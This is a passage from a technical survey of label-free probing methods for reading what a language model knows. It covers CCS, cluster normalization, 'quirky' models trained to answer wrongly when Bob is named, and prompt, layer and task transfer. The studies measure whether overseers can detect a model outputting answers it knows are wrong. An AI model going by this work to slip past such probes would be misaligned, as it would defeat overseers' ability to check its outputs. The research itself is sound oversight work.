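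If truth and Alice's opinion are the only candidates, an overseer needs two trusted answers. The answer to a question that isn't about a company determines the probe's orientation. The answer to a question about a company then shows whether the probe follows truth or Alice's opinion.

The effect did not appear on the other two models. On the original T5, the probe's accuracy on other topics was only about 60 percent under either prompt, and it seems mainly to have separated companies from everything else. On the instruction-trained T5, the probe was accurate throughout. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* also failed to reproduce the result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, no CCS probe tracked Alice's view, and the top principal component was 100 percent accurate on companies.

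Yet the prompt did change what these models answered when asked directly. This is the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Companies, default prompt | Companies, biased Alice | Other topics, default prompt | Other topics, biased Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 39 | 98 | 62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97 | 17 | 98 | 53 |
| Phi-2 | 98 | 39 | 94 | 90 |

Llama's 17 percent accuracy is far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the model must often have given Alice's answer on the purpose-built company questions. Mistral's answers also moved towards hers, but its accuracy fell on other topics too, which suggests some general confusion. A model can therefore give a character's answers while correctness remains the most salient difference between the two members of a contrast pair.

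The paper suggests that the results most likely differ because Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B. If so, implied opinions should become more salient as models grow. Running the experiment on several sizes of one model family would test this, and would also rule out differences in training data and design as explanations.

### Cluster normalization

The same paper proposes a remedy for planted features. Cluster normalization divides the questions into groups and applies the usual normalization within each group:

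1. Average x+ and x- for each pair.
2. Group the averages with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of groups itself.
3. Within each group, normalize the yes activations and the no activations separately.
4. Train CCS or another label-free probe on the result.

Averaging a pair cancels every term whose sign differs between its two members, including y, yb and ys. The word b remains, so the clusters can separate the "Banana" questions from the "Shed" questions. Within the "Banana" group, b is always +1, so yb equals y, and subtracting the group's means removes it. Truth survives the subtraction as long as each group contains about as many good reviews as bad ones.

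These are the average accuracies on the film reviews' sentiment for Mistral-7B, in percent. The test data had only ordinary normalization, so a probe had to work without knowing the clusters:

| Planted rival | Method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random word | Top principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
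| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Cluster normalization recovered most of the accuracy lost to random words, and it usually helped on the five other models too. For stated opinions, it clearly improved CCS but hardly changed the top principal component, and it made CCS worse on Phi-2. Stated opinions distracted the probes less than they did on Chinchilla. Most of Mistral's ordinary CCS probes were near chance on sentiment, but only a few tracked Alice's opinion.

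The method assumes that the average of a pair carries no information about the answer, an assumption the paper acknowledges needs more study. It could fail for film reviews, where a review's sentiment s is the same in both members and so remains in the average, as the planted word does. If the algorithm grouped the questions by sentiment, ys would equal y within the group of good reviews, and the normalization would remove truth.

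Implied opinions are harder to remove. Let c be -1 for companies and +1 for other topics, and let s now stand for the correct choice. Alice's answer is then sc, and the corresponding candidate is ysc. Suppose the clusters separate companies from other topics perfectly. Alice's candidate is then the reverse of truth among companies and identical to truth among other topics. Its mean is zero in both groups, so subtracting the cluster mean doesn't change it. Cluster normalization can therefore remove an opinion assigned at random, but not that of a character who is right on some subjects and wrong on others. Real people's opinions are mostly of the second kind. The experiments couldn't test this because none of the probes followed Alice's implied opinion.

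The paper itself says that the method doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge the model attributes to a simulated character. In a further test, the method failed to make probes less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

### Models trained to answer in two ways

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained a second set of answers into the models themselves, rather than introducing a character only in the prompt. The models included the kind EleutherAI later used to test VINC-S. They trained each of eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on twelve datasets, which gave 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it names Bob. In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high,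 such as 25 + 31 = 66.

Mallen and colleagues could therefore test whether Bob's answers replace the correct ones inside the model, and found that they do not. They measured how often a probe ranks a true statement above a false one. A linear probe trained with correct labels on the final layer scored 0.862 in Bob's contexts and 0.867 in Alice's. The models encoded the correct answer almost as clearly when they were about to give the wrong one.

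In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only in Alice's contexts and checked whether they found the correct answers in Bob's. The model's output in Alice's contexts is the correct answer, so the training labels can't show which of the two a probe has learned. In the middle layers, the probes usually still gave the correct answers when the prompt mentioned Bob. In later layers, they sometimes switched to Bob's answers, as the model did. A probe can therefore find either the truth or the model's upcoming output, and the choice of layer affects which one it finds.

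The reverse test gave a similar result. Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts did not switch to the correct answers in Alice's contexts, although the model's output did. This could mean that both sets of answers are present whichever name appears. But Bob's rules often depend on simple properties of the text, such as whether a sentence contains a word like "not", and a model might represent these properties without any training on Bob. This makes the result weaker evidence that the model stores a second set of beliefs about the world.

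When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS and the top principal component method on Alice's easy questions, the probes rarely switched to Bob's answers. On Bob's hard questions, each recovered 54 percent of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's answers and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method with labels recovered 75 percent. Training the label-free probes on all the data, including Bob's questions, reduced recovery to 15 percent for CCS and 36 percent for the top principal component.

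This is a problem for Burns's defence of CCS as a clustering method, which relied on the overseer being able to add hard questions to the training data. In the quirky models, the probes got much worse when Mallen and colleagues added harder questions, but they added Bob's contexts at the same time, so the figures don't show which change made the probes worse. The figures also don't show whether the weaker probes had learned Bob's rules or something else. Training on Alice's easy and hard questions together, without Bob's contexts, would separate the two changes.

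### New candidates and changed rankings

In the planted-word and stated-opinion experiments, the model has no random division of the questions to represent until "Banana" or Alice appears in the prompt. The prompt therefore adds a rival to truth and, on Chinchilla, makes it more salient than truth. Burns had allowed for this in his Bill Gates example. An overseer who writes the prompts can leave such characters out, but may not notice an accidental pattern in the questions that has the same effect as a planted word.

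The implied-opinion experiment is closer to the case that worries Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model works out what someone else would say. The two candidates in this experiment were similar enough in salience that the random start determined which one the search found. But this result comes from one model, one dataset and one character, and four smaller models that handled the task well showed no sign of it. It shows that a character's opinion can become a candidate when the prompt describes how the character thinks. Testing the larger claim, that models already represent the opinions of many groups and famous people, would require prompts that mention nobody.

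The quirky models learn the second set of answers in training, and the name in the prompt mostly changes which set they output. The correct answers stay readable throughout. But the direction used by an ordinary truth probe fails in some contexts, as Ying and colleagues found with pretended dishonesty, so a candidate that an overseer correctly picks in one context might not work in another.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the quirky models as evidence that correct answers remain in the activations. Instead of trying to exclude a second character, it trains one inside the model to report information the model contains, whereas a probe reads the activations from outside. This persona's reports provide another set of answers to compare with trusted facts.

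A more informative experiment on the number of candidates would put several characters in the same prompt, each wrong about a different subject, and group the resulting probes by their answers. If every character added a group, the overseer would need about three extra bits of information for eight characters. If the probes still fell into only one or two groups, salience would be limiting what the search finds, and the researcher would need labels to learn whether the model represents the other characters' opinions at all.

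## Changing the prompt, the task and the layer

Even an overseer who keeps planted words and invented characters out of the data has to choose a prompt, a set of questions and a layer, and each choice could lead the search to a different direction. If the same few candidates kept coming back, a few trusted facts might still be enough to choose among them, but nobody could finish the list if every new prompt added another. It therefore matters whether a probe found with one prompt, set of questions or layer still works with another.

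### Transfer as evidence about the count

To measure transfer, a researcher trains a probe under one set of conditions and tests it under another without retraining. Many of the studies below report AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks them the wrong way round scores 0. With a label-free probe, the researcher has to decide under the original conditions which side means "true" and keep that choice when testing under the new ones.

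If the transferred probe does as well as one trained under the new conditions, the two give nearly the same answers and count as one candidate, even if their directions are almost orthogonal. An AUROC far below 0.5 suggests two features, because errors in measuring a direction pull its AUROC towards 0.5 but don't reliably push it below. To score reliably below 0.5, the probe must have picked up something that agrees with truth under the old conditions and disagrees with it under the new ones.

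Scores near 0.5 are harder to interpret. Suppose the noise is normal and equally large in every direction, and the transferred direction has a cosine of 0.4 with the best direction under the new conditions. If the true and false statements are eight standard deviations apart, the transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.99. If they are so close that the best probe reaches only 0.82, the transferred probe falls to 0.64. The angle is the same, so poor transfer on a hard task may only mean that the researcher has measured an old candidate badly. One useful check is to train a single probe on both sets of conditions. If it does as well as two separate probes, one direction is enough for both.

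### Literal questions and Professor Smith

Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts a researcher might naturally choose for TruthfulQA. Each contained a question, a proposed answer and a request for Chinchilla to judge whether the answer was true or false. The default prompt contained nothing else. The literal prompt began with instructions to interpret each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless certain. The professor prompt presented these instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith. The team copied this text from the creators of TruthfulQA, who had found that it improved models' answers.

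The label-free probes, especially the top principal component and k-means, were less accurate with the default prompt than with the other two. In plots of the activations' first three principal components, true and false answers formed no visible clusters with the default prompt and somewhat clearer ones with the others. The literal prompt helped without mentioning the invented professor. Differences between prompts were less systematic on the other models. Probes on the original T5 were mostly near chance with every prompt, while k-means on the instruction-trained T5 did clearly better with the professor prompt.

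Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't depend on whether the prompt asks for a literal reading. But an instruction to avoid myths may also change what the model works out about an answer. Under the default prompt, the model may not have evaluated the answers properly, or it may have represented truth too weakly for the search to find. Neither case adds a new candidate. Common opinion may instead have been more prominent than truth, which would make it a second candidate, though one that Burns expected.

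A probe trained with labels could show whether truth was readable under the default prompt. The team did train such probes, but scored them on the same data they were trained on, which is too easy a test. Training a label-free probe with the literal prompt and testing it on the default activations would be more informative. If it was accurate there, truth was readable under the default prompt and the default search had missed it.

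Other changes made less difference. Farquhar and colleagues saw no major effect from using several prompt templates for each dataset, as Burns and colleagues had, instead of one. Changing the search method also left many answers the same. In every case they checked, CCS and the top principal component agreed on more questions than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would.

### A phrase after the answer

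In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger also tested whether CCS still works when the answer is followed by a full stop, a confirmation ("That's right!") or a request for a judgment ("Mark for this question:").

None of these suffixes affected accuracy on UnifiedQA. On GPT-J's last layer, the full stop made no difference, but the two phrases made CCS much less accurate on some datasets. With activations from eight layers earlier, CCS was more accurate with the phrases and about as accurate without them. Probes trained with labels worked on the last layer with every suffix.

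Roger tentatively suggests that GPT-J builds up abstract information in its middle layers, then discards what it doesn't need to predict the next token. This explanation fits the confirmation better than the request for a mark, because predicting the mark well depends on whether the answer is right. It also doesn't explain why the labelled probes succeeded, as Roger acknowledged.

That success shows that the answer was still linearly readable from the last layer. The simplest interpretation is that the suffix made an old candidate less salient. CCS may also have found another consistent feature in its place, but accuracy alone can't show that. Roger recommends using CCS on intermediate layers of GPT models.

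### Two groups of prompts

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared directions across prompts more directly in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They used labels to train linear probes on every layer of four instruction-tuned models, two Llama and two Gemma, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their statements ranged from single facts about cities to counting problems and arithmetic. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

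Because labels fix the target, a study that uses them can show whether the direction for truth changes. It can't show which feature a label-free search would find, or whether a new prompt adds a feature that such a search could find instead of truth. It also can't distinguish truth from common opinion on simple facts about cities.

Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with four prompts that ask the model to evaluate the statement and end in "Answer:". For simple facts, the probe direction found with an instruction was almost orthogonal to the one found without. But the four instructions gave closely aligned directions despite their different wording. The five conditions therefore produced roughly two directions, which makes a complete list seem more achievable.

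The team then varied parts of one prompt, "Is the following correct?", to see what caused the change:

| Prompt | Direction compared with the bare statement |
|---|---|
| Question first, ends in "Answer:" | Very different |
| Question first, ends in "Answer." | Very different |
| Question first, no "Answer" | Closely aligned |
| "Read the following sentence." first, ends in "Answer:" | Different, but less so |
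| "Green table running bright." first, ends in "Answer:" | Different, but less so |

The question alone hardly changed the direction, and the final punctuation didn't matter. Much of the change came from the word "Answer", possibly because the activation at this point reflects the answer the model is about to give, as in the later layers of the quirky models. Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the models' outputs, so this explanation is a guess.

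They also took probes trained on bare statements and tested them on activations from the prompt with the question and "Answer:". For single facts and their negations, performance dropped sharply at certain layers but not throughout the model. Where the probes still performed well, the nearly orthogonal directions ranked the statements similarly, so they count as one candidate on these inputs. For statements about how many cities on a list are in a given country, the drop was consistently large. The probes for longer lists were weaker even on bare statements, so their drop is hard to interpret. The probe for two-city lists was nearly perfect on bare statements, so weakness can't explain its drop. But with instructions, truth became readable only at later layers for these lists, which may explain part of the drop without a second feature.

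### How the layer changes the mixture

The clearest case of systematic failure is transfer to negated statements. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities and tested it on statements containing "not". From layer 4 onward, the probe was almost perfect on affirmative statements. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, it started to work on both types of statement.

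The two directions that Bürger and colleagues found, one for truth in general and one whose effect reverses with "not", explain this pattern. Suppose they are orthogonal, and truth moves an activation by g along the general direction and by h along the polarity-dependent one. A probe trained on affirmative statements points along (g, h). On a negated statement, the second contribution changes sign, so the score is proportional to:

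g × g - h × h = g² - h²

The probe works on negated statements if g is larger than h, guesses if they are equal, and gets them backwards if h is larger. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along each direction, which gives estimates of g² and h²:

| Layer | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction | Predicted result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
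| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | Reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | Chance |
| 16 | Larger | Smaller | Correct |

Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, where the two shares happen to be equal. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition inside the model rather than a universal property of truth. This matters for counting candidates because the same search can return different mixtures of the same two features at different layers. The early probe is almost perfect on one kind of statement and reversed on the other, so it isn't simply a poor measurement of truth.

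However, choosing a suitable layer doesn't remove every competing feature. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated their experiment with Alice's stated opinion at other layers of Chinchilla, the label-free probes predicted her opinion at all of them.

### More capable models, or better layers?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran a similar test on eight Llama models, also with labels. For each of six topics, such as animal classes and inventors, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the corresponding negated ones. They counted an AUROC above 0.5 as success:

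| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. They attribute the failures to the models rather than the probes, partly because four kinds of probe, including a small neural network, gave similar results on all but the weakest models. If they are right, the directions for affirmative statements and for truth in general move closer together as models improve, which would leave fewer candidate truth directions.

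The success threshold is very low, since an AUROC of 0.51 would pass. The Llama 2 7B probes failed by scoring below 0.5 on all six topics. If they were performing at chance, each topic would be about as likely to score above 0.5 as below, and this would happen only about once in 64 attempts. The probes more likely learned a feature that reverses with "not" than no useful information.

The choice of layer may also explain some of the failures. Bao and colleagues read layer 12 or 13 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the general and polarity-dependent directions are about equally strong. The calculation above predicts chance-level transfer there, with some topics slightly above 0.5 and others slightly below, which fits the observed four out of six well. Poulis and colleagues found good transfer in later layers of the same model. More capable models may therefore do better partly because they separate truth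 from polarity in earlier layers. Repeating the test at every layer of all eight models would settle this.

### From simple facts to other tasks

A probe that works on many tasks is good evidence that one feature covers them. Roger's single CCS probe for all datasets was nearly as accurate as separate probes, and Bao and colleagues found something similar with probes trained on labeled simple statements. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, these probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", although "or" was harder on three topics. They also worked on trivia and on MMLU, a set of exam questions. They generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on it, so a separate truth direction didn't seem necessary for these questions.

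The probes also classified the final answer rather than the whole prompt. When Bao and colleagues put five correct worked examples before an MMLU question, changing the last three to wrong ones made almost no difference.

One test applied a probe that had never seen a trivia question in training to the model's trivia answers, 55.3 percent of which were right. The probe accepted 80.3 percent of the answers, and 64.1 percent of those were right. This implies that only about 20 percent of the rejected answers were right. The probe was therefore useful, but it still accepted many wrong answers.

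Poulis and colleagues found that their probes did worse on statements that take several steps to check. The probes were nearly perfect on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille," which involves checking two facts. AUROC dropped to about 0.8 with three cities and changed little with four or five.

At layer 25, a probe trained on the two-city problems scored only 0.57 on the five-city ones, while a probe trained on the five-city problems scored 0.82. In the simple picture with equal noise, that corresponds to a cosine of about 0.2. This could mean that counting uses another feature, or that the five-city probe relies partly on clues in the wording. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out surface features, including statement length. The transferred probe was near chance rather than reversed, so the evidence for a second feature is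 much weaker here than with negation.

Some of these differences disappeared when the prompt included instructions. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts with bare statements, but their average AUROC rose to 0.96 with instructions. Instructions also improved transfer in the Gemma models, but mainly from counting problems to simple facts. Poor transfer under one prompt is therefore not enough to show that two tasks need separate candidates.

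Salience also varies greatly between tasks. These are the shares of the total variation at layer 25, in percent:

| Statement | Along the truth direction | Along the largest direction orthogonal to it |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 17.0 | 29.3 |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3 | 18.5 |
| Counting among two cities | 3.3 | 11.6 |
| Counting among five cities | 1.1 | 42.6 |
| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.0 | 32.6 |

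A probe trained with labels separated right from wrong one-step arithmetic well, although truth accounted for only 1 percent of the variation. Good transfer with labels therefore shows that a candidate feature exists, but a label-free search that favours salient features could easily miss it. Contrast pairs might help by cancelling whatever the two texts have in common, but Poulis and colleagues didn't use them.

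### Truth in general and truth in context

Earlier sentences can change whether a statement is true. "The children are wet" is more likely to be true after "Four children are playing in some water." A model might represent how plausible a statement is by itself and how likely it is given the preceding text. Both obey the negation rule, so they could be two candidates.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* tests this with labelled and label-free probes on Llama 2 7B and 13B and two versions of OLMo 7B. The label-free methods are CCS and a new variant, contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), which looks for a plane in which x+ and x- are mirror images. The researchers trained the probes on hypotheses with or without a supporting or contradicting premise, then checked how the premise changed the probability of each hypothesis.

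These results are for the most accurate layer of Llama 2 7B on EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions:

| Method | Premises in training | Accuracy | Probability with a supporting premise | With no premise | With a contradicting premise | Relative effect of gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with labels | No | 93% | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Logistic regression, with labels | Yes | 96% | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
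| CCR, without labels | No | 63% | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 1.04 |
| CCR, without labels | Yes | 87% | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The last column shows the effect of replacing the premise with random letters. A value of 1 means the random letters move the probability as far as the real premise does. Unrelated sentences had similar effects, so the probes responded to some changes that have nothing to do with truth.

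The labelled probe responded strongly to premises even though its training data contained none. This suggests that context mostly moves a statement along an existing direction rather than creating another. The researchers also found no layer where a probe was accurate but insensitive to premises, which is evidence against a separate feature for truth without context. This evidence covers only the directions their methods found.

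CCR changed much more with the training data. When trained without premises, it may have measured truth badly or found another feature, such as how plausible the hypothesis sounds. The second explanation is realistic for SNLI, the paper's other dataset, because earlier research had shown that the wording of its hypotheses often reveals the label. On SNLI, CCR trained without premises was 63 percent accurate but hardly responded to premises. In this case, the label-free search may pick a different candidate feature even though the labelled direction still works.

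An intervention in Llama 2 13B supports a shared direction. The researchers moved the activations of a premise towards "false" along each method's direction. This lowered the same probe's probability for hypotheses that follow from the premise, by at most about ten percentage points, and raised its probability for hypotheses that the premise contradicts. CCR's direction had a larger effect than logistic regression's, so a less accurate direction can affect the model's computation more.

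After instruction tuning, the readings in OLMo's later layers depended more on whether the prompt labelled a premise correct or incorrect, and less on the model's own evaluation of the premise. A probe could therefore give different results before and after tuning while tracking the same feature, because the tuned model relies more on the prompt's labels.

### Model size and instruction tuning without labels

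In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied CCS to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. They paired safe statements with harmful ones, for example "Feminists advocate equality" with a hostile claim about feminists. They made a "Yes" version and a "No" version of each statement, which gave four probabilities per pair.

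Their contradiction index measures whether a probe accepts or rejects both statements together. If p1 and p2 are the probabilities for the safe and harmful statements with "Yes", and q1 and q2 are those with "No", the index is:

p1p2 + q1q2

If p1 is 0.92, p2 is 0.14, q1 is 0.08 and q2 is 0.86, the index is about 0.20, which indicates clear separation. If all four probabilities are 0.5, the index is 0.5. A second measure, polar consistency, shows whether accepting the safe statement gets about the same probability as rejecting the harmful one. Polar consistency is also zero when all four probabilities are equal, so it is informative only alongside the accuracy and the contradiction index.

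Larger models separated the statements at many more layers:

| Models | Layers with at least 62.5% accuracy | Layers with at least 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 billion parameters | 19% | 1.6% |
| 2 billion parameters or more | 52.4% | 28% |

Instruction-tuned versions of the larger models were more accurate, varied less and had lower contradiction indices. This agrees with the trend Bao and colleagues found using labels. But the small models are mostly older and include different architectures, so size isn't the only difference.

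As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". On the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average. The index differed by only 0.07 between pairs made with "not" and a set that also included freely reworded pairs. The probes therefore responded to the meaning of "not" and were fairly robust to rewording, which suggests that rewording alone needn't add a candidate.

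The study trained a new probe at each layer and averaged the results of ten runs. It didn't test whether probes from different layers give the same answers, and the averages could hide runs that found different features. In most pairs of statements, the safe one is also more accurate and more socially acceptable, so a probe could score well by tracking any of these properties.

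## Political leaning, toxicity and other rivals in ordinary data

Ordinary data also contain properties that could compete with truth, even though no one planted them. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on several datasets with such properties. They mostly used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is trained only to predict text.

### One statement, two ways to sort it

LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. The researcher writes two prompts, one claiming that the statement is left-wing and the other that it is factually correct, and asks in both whether the claim is true or false. Only the prompt indicates whether the researcher wants to sort the statements by political leaning or by correctness. Civil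 Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, allows the same test with toxicity and sexual explicitness.

Political leaning can pass the negation test in the same way as a planted word.

Canavan and colleagues compared CCS and the top principal component with two methods that use labels from an easier task, comparing numbers. One trains a probe only on the number comparisons, and the other also trains with the CCS loss on the new data. They also tested bootstrapped few-shot labeling, which uses prompts instead of probes. The model first labels some examples without help. The researcher puts those examples and their labels into a new prompt, has the model label more examples, and repeats.

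In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used eight examples per prompt in the second round of bootstrapping and 128 in the last. On school mathematics, prompts with random labels reached at most about 61 percent accuracy and prompts with correct labels about 68 percent. Bootstrapping closed much of this kind of gap without any correct labels, though on mathematics it needed at least two rounds to help much.

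When the prompt asked for political leaning or toxicity, the methods did well. These are the properties their labels matched best when the prompt asked for the other one:

| Method | LIAR, prompt asks for correctness | Civil Comments, prompt asks for explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | Leaning | Toxicity or a near tie |
| Top principal component | Leaning | Toxicity or a near tie |
| Probe trained on number comparisons | Leaning | Toxicity or a near tie |
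| CCS plus number comparisons | Leaning | Toxicity or a near tie |
| Ensembles of random probes | Leaning | Toxicity or a near tie |
| Ensembles of principal components | Correctness | Toxicity or a near tie |
| Bootstrapped few-shot | Leaning | Explicitness |

No method followed the prompt on both datasets. Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning and toxicity are more salient to the model, and that the methods mostly find the most salient feature. The Civil Comments result is weaker because it includes near ties and a comment can be both toxic and explicit. On LIAR, an 8-billion-parameter model may also not have learned whether many of the statements are correct, which would make truth hard to find even without a rival feature.

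Labels for the political statements themselves could be enough to rule out political leaning, although labels from an easy task weren't. If one probe tracks truth perfectly and another tracks leaning, the leaning probe has a 3 percent chance of being right about all five of five randomly chosen statements. Telling weak probes apart takes many more labels. If the truth probe is 60 percent accurate, the leaning probe is 50 percent accurate and their errors are unrelated, an overseer needs about 130 trusted answers to pick the truth probe 95 percent of the time.

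### Adding up many probes

The idea behind ensembles is that one of many label-free predictors may be the right one, even if the most salient one isn't. Canavan and colleagues combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, using two ways of weighting them. The probes were either random directions or the first principal components of the contrast-pair differences.

Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time. A new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half the examples, and -1 otherwise. This keeps probes with opposite signs from cancelling out, but agreement provides little information for choosing the signs of principal components. Their scores are uncorrelated, and two uncorrelated scores with a joint normal distribution agree in sign exactly half the time. Small departures from that distribution therefore decide many of the signs.

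The other rule gives each probe a weight based on how well it ranks the number comparisons:

weight ∝ exp((AUROC - 0.5) / 0.1)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. If one component out of 128 reaches 0.9 and the rest are at chance, it gets 30 percent of the total weight. This is a soft version of Burns's proposal, except that the trusted answers come from an easier subject.

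The top component alone followed political leaning on LIAR, so the information that moved the ensembles towards correctness must have come from later components. LIAR therefore contains at least two candidates, and the one the overseer wants isn't the most salient. The later components needn't each be a separate candidate, since many weak components can share one truth feature. The ensembles' success also doesn't show that they were accurate, because an ensemble close to chance on both correctness and leaning could still match correctness more often.

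On Civil Comments, the same ensembles still matched toxicity at least about as well as they matched explicitness. Adding up components favours whichever property has the largest weighted scores, even if it isn't the one in the prompt, so the rule that reduced the influence of political leaning may still let toxicity dominate. Canavan and colleagues also tried scaling every probe's scores to the same variance, so that the most salient directions would count for less. This made the ensembles worse on mathematics problems with a professor's suggested answer in the prompt.

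### Mathematics mixed with politics

Some questions have no correct answer for a search to find. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political claims such as that the law should protect the right to bear arms, and tested methods on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to the political claims. If G stands for the scores on mathematics and P for those on politics, they measured relative confidence as:

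½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G - mean of P)²)

Suppose the mathematics scores are 1 and -1 in equal numbers. Relative confidence is 96 percent if the political scores are 0.2 and -0.2, and 50 percent if they are also 1 and -1. If a method instead separates the two subjects, giving one a mean score of 1 and the other a mean of -1, with a variance of 0.1 within each, relative confidence is below 5 percent.

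Every label-free or easy-to-hard method scored below 60 percent, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics questions. CCS mostly separated mathematics from politics. Both members of a contrast pair have the same question source, and the source divides this dataset evenly, as "Banana" and "Shed" did.

Bootstrapped few-shot labeling was good at mathematics, but Canavan and colleagues report that it came to classify all politically liberal answers as correct. This labeling resembles Roger's groups of facts, in which a search can set the sign of each group separately. Trusted answers about mathematics would support this labeling and one that marks every conservative answer as correct equally well, so an overseer who checked only the mathematics would have no reason to suspect a political bias.

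### When truth hardly varies

Label-free methods are often used to look for rare failures, and this rarity makes truth less salient. If 99 percent of examples are safe, a feature that is 1 for safe examples and -1 for malicious ones has a variance of only about 0.04, compared with 1 for an even split. Features that divide the data evenly therefore have a large advantage.

Canavan and colleagues tested this on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which download and run malicious software. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons, which was not trained on these sequences, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger Llama model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Performance was low even on balanced data, and they attribute this partly to salient features such as text length.

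Results on mathematics were less predictable. Training only on correct solutions hurt CCS and the top principal component, as expected. But training only on incorrect solutions worked about as well as balanced training or better, even though normalization should remove the truth signal when every solution is incorrect. This may be because the model classifies some incorrect solutions as correct, so the feature that tracks its own classification still varies.

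### Searching for labels instead of directions

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the search over labelings from Wen and colleagues, gives each set of labels a score:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) - (number of contradictions)

Each log probability is for one label given all the others, and the weight α usually starts at 50. For example, ICM might label the claims that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, along with the reverse of each. There are 16 ways to label these four claims true or false, but only four give each claim and its reverse opposite labels. Of those four, the model's predictions favour the two that give the honesty and correct-code claims the same label, and the meaning of "harmless" favours labelling both "true". Because the labels are words, ICM can use their meaning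 to decide which group of claims is true, which CCS leaves open.

The search has four steps:

1. Give eight randomly chosen examples random labels and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model considers most likely, given the other labels.
3. Resolve new contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on. Then return to step 2.

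The contradiction check also rules out the trivial solution of labeling everything "true". Such labels predict one another very well, and without the check the search almost always settled on them for Alpaca, a dataset of paired replies from an assistant.

Step 2 also helps explain why a bad start can trap the search. Suppose that in each of two different labelings, every label is the most likely one given the rest. Once the search has completed either labeling, step 2 proposes no changes, so the search can't reach the other even if it scores higher. Wen and colleagues found that starting with the model's unaided predictions for every example often trapped the search, as random labels did, while starting with no labels gave nearly random results.

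Wen and colleagues also built a task that they expected ICM to fail, using pairs of poems in which the better poem is always the one that mentions the sun. The prompt only asks which poem is better, and ICM did no better than guessing. They conclude that the method can't elicit a concept that isn't salient to the model. But a model that sees enough labelled pairs could probably spot the rule, and labels based on it would then predict one another well. Eight random labels all match the sun rule only once in 256 attempts, so the search may never have come near this highly coherent labeling.

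### Whether repeated runs agree

Wen and colleagues trained models on the labels that ICM found and compared them with models trained on existing labels. The table shows accuracy in percent with the spread over three runs. The last column uses the limit from Marx and colleagues to calculate how much two equally accurate models could disagree:

| Task | ICM labels | Existing labels | Largest possible disagreement |
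|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 78.1 ± 0.5 | 46% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 ± 0.6 | 92.0 ± 1.0 | 18% |
| Alpaca | 68.0 ± 0.7 | 65.5 ± 0.6 | 64% |
| Guessing an author's gender | 79.7 ± 0.4 | 80.5 ± 0.3 | 41% |

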